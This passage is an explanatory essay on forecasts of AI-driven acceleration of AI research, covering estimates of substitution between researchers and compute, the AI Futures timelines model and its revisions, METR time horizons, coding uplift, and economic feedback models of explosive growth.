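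With Davidson and Houlden's median values, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, the long-run r is 2.4 if σ is above 1 and 1.2 if σ is 1. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its ceiling, the long-run r is zero and progress slows. Even then, there could be a one-off speed-up. In the table's example it would be at most twofold, which matches the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

### Two answers from the same companies

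Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have used much more computing power for each employee. They therefore measured σ as the slope of the relationship between computing per employee and the ratio of wages to the price of computing.

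The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two are strong substitutes. On this estimate, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee.

But the same amount of computing power may yield less knowledge as models grow. An experiment that was informative when the best model was GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, measuring experiments by the number of near-frontier training runs a company could afford. The cost of such a run rose faster than wages, because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. This time they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable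 from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

Both estimates of σ rely on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if it was the same factor throughout, but if the factor changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

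The near-frontier estimate is especially vulnerable because, with a fixed ratio, the number of near-frontier runs a company can do never changes. The analysis therefore has to estimate the effect of an input that it assumes is constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit looks almost perfect.

That estimate also implies that ideas barely became harder to find, contrary to the evidence from most other fields. If companies could run only a constant number of near-frontier experiments, and extra labour were useless without more of them, total research effort would have been constant for a decade, yet algorithms kept improving quickly. It is more likely that σ is well above zero, that companies ran a growing number of useful experiments each year, or that they learned a good deal from smaller experiments.

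Whitfill and Wu tentatively present both answers without choosing between them. They later joined Cunningham and colleagues on a 2026 paper that describes the findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also leaves the question open, because its model covers only how well AI labour can replace human labour, not experiments.

### Fewer, smaller and better experiments

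Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill (2025), as well as Whitfill and Wu, to argue that experiments could hold back the whole loop. Companies devote a large share of their computing to experiments, which supports this argument, since they wouldn't pay for so many if careful thought worked as well. But they made that choice while skilled researchers were scarce. With thousands of times more research labour, a company might put far more thought into each experiment.

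Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to learn more from the same computing power. AI researchers could check the code for bugs before a run, choose the most informative test, stop it as soon as the answer was clear and study the results in much more depth. They could also run smaller tests. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4.

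These savings would raise the initial speed-up, but they don't guarantee continued acceleration. If AI researchers can learn from runs a thousand times smaller than people need, the company gets a one-time thousandfold increase in useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed factor leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. AI would permanently overcome a shortage of experiments only if each generation could learn from smaller experiments than the last.

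More efficient software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson note that if a better algorithm allowed a laptop to train a model like GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps as long as experiments on models like GPT-3 remain useful. If researchers need to test models close to the frontier, the same algorithm also improves the frontier model, and the company can run no more relevant experiments than before.

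Fixed hardware may limit some kinds of software research more than others. Work on prompting, fine-tuning and the tools around a model needs few large training runs, so extra AI labour could speed it up even with fixed chips. A new design for the main training run, however, may have to be tested at close to full size. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company with abundant AI labour and scarce chips would shift towards research that needs less compute, and might even abandon machine learning for programs that AI writes directly. The shift towards low-compute research seems likely, but it would help only until that research ran short of improvements.

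Surveys give some support to the view that researchers can cope with fewer chips. In interviews for the forecasting project AI 2027, AI researchers estimated that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden report that, with a few other assumptions, this implies a 21-fold speed-up when AI takes over the research. But a researcher who loses nine tenths of the chips can drop the least useful experiments first, and each further cut would remove more useful ones. Replacing each person with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast would leave one nine-hundredth as much computing power for each unit of research labour, a far larger cut than the researchers were asked to consider.

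## The AI Futures model: from automated coder to superintelligence

The software-only model measures time from the point when AI can replace every human AI researcher, so it gives a length of time but no calendar date. The forecasts behind AI 2027 estimate both. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. In the ending where companies race each other, AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December.

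One supporting forecast estimates when AI will take over coding, and another estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. In December 2025 the group replaced both with a single model, the AI Futures Model, which it revised in April and August 2026. Davidson measured the gap between partial and full automation in effective compute, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues at first relied mainly on the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

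### The milestones

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (2025 forecasts) | Any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, with 30 AI agents for every human engineer, on 5% of the company's computing power |
| Automated coder (from December 2025) | Enough coding that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software |
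| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, including choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the best human researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with a lead over the best human researcher twice as large as that person's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, with a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional |

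An automated coder can be slower and more expensive than a superhuman coder, so it should arrive a little earlier.

"Twice as large" refers to a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher is four times as good as the median one, a superintelligent researcher is 16 times as good as the best. Nobody has a test for that level of ability, so the last milestones are much harder to recognise than the first.

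### From 15 minutes to ten years

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks. In 2025 it reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though with few data points. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) chose a doubling time of 4.5 months and started from a horizon of 15 minutes, the length of the longest tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time.

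Lifland thought AI able to do six-month projects reliably could replace a company's coders. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clearer feedback, and the people who set the benchmark times were not the best engineers. On some of METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew it. Lifland therefore raised the requirement on METR's scale to ten work-years of 2,000 hours each, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic estimated a month and a half.

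Getting from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months at a steady 4.5 months each, which gives a date in 2031. The median forecast for a superhuman coder was earlier, August 2027, because both forecasters expected AI to speed up AI research along the way, and Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last even without that speedup.

Lifland gave more weight to a second method, which adds up the remaining gaps one by one. It starts from AI that scores as well as the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which he and Jurkovic expected in about 2026. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace, by Lifland and by professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch:

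| Remaining gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Work without automatic feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 74.6 |

Only the estimates for longer tasks and lower costs had much data behind them. Jurkovic based an estimate for work without feedback on AI performing about as well on METR's messier tasks as it had on tidy ones 7 to 15 months earlier. FutureSearch expected a much larger gap, partly because AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores about ten times as often as human experts did, which suggests that the agents depended on feedback.

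This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. With factors outside the models included, Lifland's own median was 2030, and Jurkovic's and Kokotajlo's were both 2028. In the models, 2027 was among the most likely single years, but these forecasters did not think a superhuman coder was more likely than not to arrive by then. Press reports have often failed to make such distinctions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports substantial errors in several articles, including one in the *Guardian* about an expert who had delayed his date for the possible destruction of humanity.

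### A century of research in a year

After the superhuman coder, the 2025 forecast no longer uses time horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without AI's help and with no increase in training compute. They then divided this time by how much AI would speed up the research:

calendar time = human-only time / AI speed-up

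The speed-up grows while AI crosses each gap, so the division has to be done in small steps. The last column below is a simplified calculation that uses the median inputs and assumes that the speed-up rises by the same percentage with each equal step across the gap:

| Gap | Human-only time, median and 80% range | AI speed-up, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
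| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

AI would do 118 years of human research in less than a year. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the full simulation gave a median of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100.

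Kokotajlo and Lifland based the four years in the first row on three possibilities. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that the missing skills would need only new training environments, which people could build in about two years. They gave the remaining 60% to obstacles that would take people about five years, either because training needed far more compute or because AI companies first had to solve a scientific problem, such as how to learn from less data.

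The initial speed-up of five is much smaller than the speed-up in coding, which they guessed might be about a hundredfold. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

These estimates are judgements, and there was little evidence for the last gap, whose 80% range extends to a million years. The total is short mostly because the speed-up grows from one milestone to the next. If the speed-up stayed at five times, the 118 years of work would take about 24.

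### How the growth law changes the gap

The required horizon affects the date much less if growth accelerates. Suppose that AI has a horizon of 16 hours and that the next doubling takes four months. The table compares doublings that always take four months with doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before:

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
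|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (160 hours) | 3.3 | 13 months | 12 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 21 months |
| Three work-years | 8.6 | 34 months | 24 months |
| 125 work-years | 13.9 | 56 months | 31 months |
| Infinite | infinitely many | never | 40 months |

In the accelerating case, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, which never exceeds 40. This is the growth law with a p of about 1.15. If one forecaster thinks AI needs a horizon of one year and another thinks it needs 125 years, their dates differ by 28 months under exponential growth but by only ten months under accelerating growth.

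METR usually reports the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, but the required horizons are for 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's finding that the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If the 16 hours are a 50% horizon, reaching any of the finite requirements takes another 2.3 doublings, which adds about nine months if doublings are steady. If doublings accelerate, it adds about six months to the wait for a one-month horizon, four months for a one-year horizon and two months for a 125-year horizon.

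The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the original forecast in 2025 on the grounds that its accelerating curve largely fixed the date whatever the starting horizon. The arithmetic supports this. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve goes to infinity after 45 months. The next table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's requirement of ten work-years from much lower starting points, leaving out any help from AI:

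| Starting horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 thousandths of a second | 145 months | 43 months |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60,000 delays the accelerating forecast by about half a year, even though AI that could work for only a few thousandths of a second would be more than four years from replacing programmers.

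In notes to a May 2025 revision, Lifland answers that the chance of acceleration should depend on the horizon. Someone who starts with much weaker AI should think it less likely that acceleration has already begun. The revised model makes acceleration more likely as horizons get longer, which moved the median of the time-horizon method back by five months.

That deals with the absurd starting points, but the 10% is still a guess, and it can't have applied throughout METR's record, which starts in 2019 with horizons of a few seconds. If it had, and doublings had shortened to four months by the time the horizon reached 16 hours, doublings between 2019 and early 2025 would have averaged about a year, but METR measured seven months. So any acceleration of this kind must have begun later, and the forecast date depends heavily on when it began.

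The forecasters accepted several of titotal's other points. They agreed that a graph they had posted online did not show their model's typical path to a superhuman coder in 2027, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out. They also withdrew an argument for acceleration that relied on companies releasing models sooner after training them.

Other corrections made a larger difference. The May 2025 revision moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029, mainly because the original had not properly allowed for software improvements becoming harder to find. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in their code that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In their example, the speed-up halfway to that point should have been 1.87 times, but the code gave 3.06. The error had made the median about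 nine months too early.

### How coding and research taste speed up progress

The AI Futures Model, like Davidson's, measures AI's general level by effective compute. It first converts METR's trend over time into a relationship between effective compute and time horizon. Extending that relationship to the required horizon gives the effective compute needed for an automated coder. The rest of the model calculates how soon a company gets there and what happens afterwards:

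research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = research effort × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of software, and experiment throughput is how much experimental work the company gets done. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, so the company can set up experiments faster. But experiments also need computing power, and in the model coding labour and computing power are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Even unlimited coding labour would therefore multiply the rate of progress by only a finite amount. That amount is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 2 to 201.

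Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It multiplies the value of every experiment, so the shortage of computing power does not cap its effect. In Lifland's December 2025 estimates, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The model places AI on the same scale and raises its taste by a fixed number of standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, so the company's average taste improves slowly at first and much faster once AI's taste is better than everyone's.

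After AI has taken over all the research, it is possible to ask whether better taste alone could keep progress accelerating. Suppose that computing power and coding stop improving, and that each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste. Research effort is then proportional to S^m, so

dS/dt is proportional to S^(1+m−β)

This is the growth law again, with p = 1 + m − β. A singularity occurs if m is larger than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. Lifland's median values are about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β. The ratio m/β, which corresponds to r, is therefore 0.79, and each doubling of AI's speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. The AI 2027 forecast used values of r between 1.56 and 2.77, so each doubling took 22% to 36% less time than the one before.

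The new model's median case therefore has no explosion from taste alone, although 38% of Lifland's simulations have one. AI can still become superintelligent in the other simulations, because the company keeps buying chips and better coding still helps a little. In the model, the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence was 26% within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and manufacturing chips.

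Focusing on taste makes sense if experiments are the main bottleneck, because better taste speeds up progress without requiring more of them. But there is much less evidence about taste than about coding. To estimate how fast AI's taste improves, the model uses how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. It also extends the scale of human taste far beyond any human. On Lifland's numbers, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and nobody knows whether experiments that good exist. The model's upper limit on taste is also an estimate.

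### Why the dates moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

These medians include each forecaster's adjustments for what the models leave out. The models' own dates moved further than the forecasters' medians. With Lifland's median inputs, the accelerating version of the 2025 time-horizon model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. About two years of the difference came from modeling AI as less helpful before that point. New estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about a year each. Most of the delay therefore came from corrections to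 the model rather than disappointing progress in AI.

Progress in AI did cause most of the shift back toward earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), agentic coding had improved faster than the group expected. METR's updated measurements showed a faster trend, which models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

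The earlier example, though rough, suggests that the new doubling time matters more than the new requirement. Starting from 16 hours with steady doublings, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings a three-year horizon forward by 13 months. Reducing the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by another six months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the two changes bring the date forward by nine months and three months.

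When asked why Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates still differed, the AI Futures Project first cited the doubling time, since Lifland expects the trend to slow somewhat more than Kokotajlo does. They have also disagreed about the required horizon. In December 2025 Lifland estimated it at about 125 years, which Kokotajlo thought was far more than coding needed.

The growth law can change the date more than either of these inputs. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with an exponential one in December 2025, the model's date for an automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential version gave 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports an even wider spread, from 2028 to 2049, depending on the one parameter that controls whether doublings get easier or harder. The note criticises the AI Futures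 Model for being so sensitive to time horizons and offers an alternative with eight parameters instead of 33, which is easier to check but doesn't settle the value of any disputed parameters it leaves out.

### Beyond 16 hours

METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to do them to learn how long they take. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, which would make it hard to tell whether they were growing exponentially or on course to become infinite.

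Even with perfect measurements, it might take a while to tell whether the trend is steady or accelerating. In the example with four-month doublings, the horizon grows from 16 hours to 128 hours in a year if the trend is steady, and to about 167 hours if it is accelerating. After two years, the horizon on the accelerating trend is more than six times as long, but by then both horizons are over 1,000 hours.

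The existing record is still good evidence that AI went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours within a few years, and it can rank systems below the limit. It also gives the recent doubling time, though with some flaws. More skilled people tended to do the longer tasks, and METR's curve-fitting method can give a model a shorter horizon even when it improves on some tasks. The 80% horizon may remain measurable for longer because it is about a fifth as long. If horizons double every four months, that would give METR roughly another nine months of measurements.

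The faster doubling since 2024 does not show that the curve is heading for infinity. Kokotajlo thinks a more likely explanation is that companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from trial and error. They can't keep increasing it at that rate once it accounts for most of their training compute. Scores on other tests also began rising faster, including on tests where there was no theoretical reason to expect acceleration.

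It is also unclear whether horizons should ever become infinite. Kokotajlo argues that they must if AI eventually does better than people on tasks of every length. But METR measures how often AI succeeds, not whether it does better than people. By the same standard, the people who set METR's benchmark times have a horizon of only about 90 minutes. AI could be better than any human at five-year projects and still fail at most of them, and its measured horizon would then be finite. Measurements up to 16 hours therefore cannot establish what horizon an automated coder needs.

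In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that this was a serious weakness and added two other ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolates the leading company's revenue as AI becomes more capable. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help.

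Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the starting value:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to an uplift of 20, doubling every 5 months | Months, doubling every 3.5 months |
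|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 31 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |

The lowest value comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The highest is the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey of April 2026. A survey seven months earlier gave 1.25, and after a correction for an unusually capable new model, the two surveys imply a doubling time of about three and a half months. The surveys are weak evidence of the level or the trend, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them and the earlier figure came from some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool.

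A reader of the update objected that no speed-up shows that AI can work without people. If engineers still had to do 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, the uplift would be 20, but a company that laid off its engineers would have nobody to do that 5%. AI could therefore provide an uplift of 20 without being an automated coder, although it could also have a long time horizon without being one.

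All three methods gave similar dates, and the group's forecasts became slightly earlier and more confident. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation. The methods also share the rest of the model, including everything after the automated coder. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies would make the dates later.

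## Economic feedback models of 2026 and their first calibration

The AI Futures Model follows a single AI company, while economists have mostly asked what happens when AI takes over tasks throughout the economy, including research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose equation for ideas most of these models use, described two possible outcomes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017).

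Economists first expressed Good's argument as a form of the growth law. They then divided work into tasks and modeled machines taking over more of them over time. Growth could speed up without limit if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas, but tasks that stayed hard to automate could hold back the rest. Economists still disagree about how strong this effect would be.

### Weak links

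In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the hard tasks "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

The argument assumes that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1. Suppose that a product takes ten equally important tasks, that each starts with an output of 1, and that σ is 0.5. Total output is then

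Y = 10 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

Now let machines do some of the tasks a thousand times as well as people did, while people carry on with the others as before:

| Tasks automated | Total output if σ = 0.5 | Total output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 9 of 10 | 9.9 | 501 |
| 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With weak links, nearly all the gain comes from automating the last task. Machines a million times as good as people would leave the first three figures in the middle column almost unchanged. Moving the displaced workers to the remaining tasks helps more, raising output to 4 with five tasks automated and to about 92 with nine, but output still has a ceiling until the last task is automated. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, uses software as a real-world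 example. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

The same arithmetic applies inside a research laboratory. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds a similar model of AI research. Its "capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do, so raising it corresponds to moving down the rows of the table. Its "efficiency" is how much AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over, and weak links quickly reduce the benefit of raising it. The software-only model avoids this problem by assuming that AI does every task from the start.

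### How slowly the weak links might go

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated how much automation had contributed to US growth, then built a model in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of automation in American business since 1950, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, though not until around 2060.

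Growth accelerates slowly in this model because of weak links. Even when rapidly improving machines do most tasks, the tasks left to slowly improving people limit output. Automating a task also brings almost no immediate gain, because a firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. In the US data, machines improved by at least three percentage points a year more than people did. At a three-point difference, a machine takes 23 years to become twice as productive relative to the worker it replaced.

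AI may not keep to that pace. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has been falling by about two thirds a year. If the cost of running AI fell equally fast, the cost of a newly automated task would halve in less than eight months. So the historical figure could be a poor guide to how much AI improves at a task after taking it over, even if weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think.

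The history is also hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti find that 87% of the growth in US business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. To decide which tasks firms had automated each year, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also warn that their numbers are preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes much later dates from an earlier version of the paper, with output only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

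Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even the fastest scenario is too slow. Growth in that scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because of earlier automation. Seventy years of data can't settle this, because no machine could do general office or research work for nearly all of that time. The weak-links formula shows how much depends on the last few tasks, but not when AI will be able to do them.

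These dates also do not refer to AI capability. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but argues that its effect on total growth will be modest in the meantime. AI could therefore become superhuman at research well before the economic statistics changed much.

### Loops that accelerate only together

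AI can feed back into its own growth through production as well as research. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (2026), Tom Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek combined these processes in one model. Better software helps people and AI design better chips, better chips help them write better software, and both raise economic output, some of which pays for more research and computing power. Davidson's 2023 model also had these links. The 2026 paper's main result is a condition for when the links together make growth accelerate.

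A simplified case with two kinds of research shows why the links between them matter. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up research on itself by 0.7% and research on the other by 0.4%. If only software improves, each 1% gain speeds up software research by 0.7%, so percentage growth falls. If both improve by 1%, both kinds of research speed up by 1.1%, so percentage growth rises. Together they follow the growth law with a p of 1.1, although either one alone would have a p of 0.7.

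With more sectors, the calculation uses a table of how strongly progress in each sector speeds up the others. The largest eigenvalue of that table measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops. Growth accelerates when this eigenvalue is above 1, even if no loop would be strong enough alone.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar condition for competing AI companies, which requires feedback to outpace the rising difficulty of research. Improvements that companies share can push the whole field over the threshold even when no single company has crossed it. A forecaster who measured r at only one company could therefore miss an acceleration that depended on companies copying one another.

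To calibrate their model, Davidson and colleagues needed labour's share of income, the returns to research in each sector and the share of tasks that AI has taken over:

| Automation | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 8% of tasks in every sector | long-run growth doubles |
| 13% of tasks in every sector | growth becomes explosive |
| All software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere | singularity within six years |

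In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plainer account of the work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished much less than those in other fields. An earlier set of guesses, in Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated Will AI Progress Accelerate*, had the same ranking. They put the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

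The gap between 8% and 13% is small because of how feedback adds up. If every 1% gain produces a further gain of s%, which produces another in turn, the total is 1 + s + s² + …, or 1/(1 − s). A feedback strength s of 0.5 doubles the original gain, 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and at 1 the sum has no limit. An economy could therefore be close to the threshold while growing only a few times faster than usual.

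Crossing the threshold need not lead to anything dramatic soon. With a growth exponent of 1.1, output that initially grows at 3% a year takes 333 years to reach infinity. A quantity that initially grows fast enough to triple in a year, as the efficiency of AI algorithms has done, takes nine years. Davidson and colleagues warn that the wait may be many decades near the threshold. The six-year result comes from a case in which AI does all the software research and growth is already very fast.

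### Does 13% survive weak links?

The 13% threshold depends on σ between tasks being exactly 1. In that case, enough AI work on 13% of the tasks can raise output without limit. If σ is 0.5, even infinite AI work on 13% of tasks raises output by only 15%, or by 32% if the displaced workers move to other tasks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and think bottlenecks matter in practice. They expect that as AI workers became abundant, each additional one would raise output less and growth would trail off.

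They reply that AI could take over new tasks fast enough to make up for it. In the ten-task example, AI would move down the rows before the gain from each row ran out. Jones and Tonetti's model also allows for this, and income in the model becomes infinite when the last weak links disappear. The two pairs of results, six years and several decades, therefore reflect different assumptions about both the pace of automation and σ.

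Past growth gives reason to distrust the low threshold of 13%. Jones and Tonetti attribute most US productivity growth since 1950 to machines taking over more tasks, yet growth stayed roughly steady. Earlier machines did little of the research, though, so the feedback loops that matter most in the newer model were weak. Still, the 13% figure is better read as describing a world without bottlenecks than as a milestone for forecasters to watch for.

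### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues narrowed the question to AI research and tried to fill in the numbers. They asked whether AI progress is already in self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that its percentage rate would keep rising even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as three terms multiplied together:

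returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The product measures how much further improvement an initial improvement produces in one pass through the feedback loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms again. If a 1% improvement produces a further improvement of more than 1%, progress accelerates.

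The returns to research are the familiar r, or λ/β. In the software-only model, AI does all the research, and making it 1% more efficient is like adding 1% more researchers, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues need those two terms because people still do much of the work.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. Their inputs are:

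| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1 | algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and research effort also triples |
| Rise in research effort per index point | unknown | no study measures it directly |
| Response of the index to efficiency | 6.5 | how the index rises with training compute |

The value of 6.5 means that the index rises by 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.72 times as efficient (one unit on a natural-logarithm scale), and by about 15 points when they become ten times as efficient. One point therefore corresponds to an efficiency gain of 1/6.5, or about 15% in logarithmic terms. With returns to research of 1, the next gain of the same size needs 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself if one point of capability supplies at least that much extra effort.

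The verdict does not depend on the index's scale. If Epoch AI doubled every score, the 6.5 would become 13, each point would add half as much effort, and the product would be the same. But the calculation assumes that better algorithms raise the index in the same way as more computing power does.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the unknown term from Anthropic's experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the first version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point ((ln 4)/16 = 0.087), below the 15% threshold.

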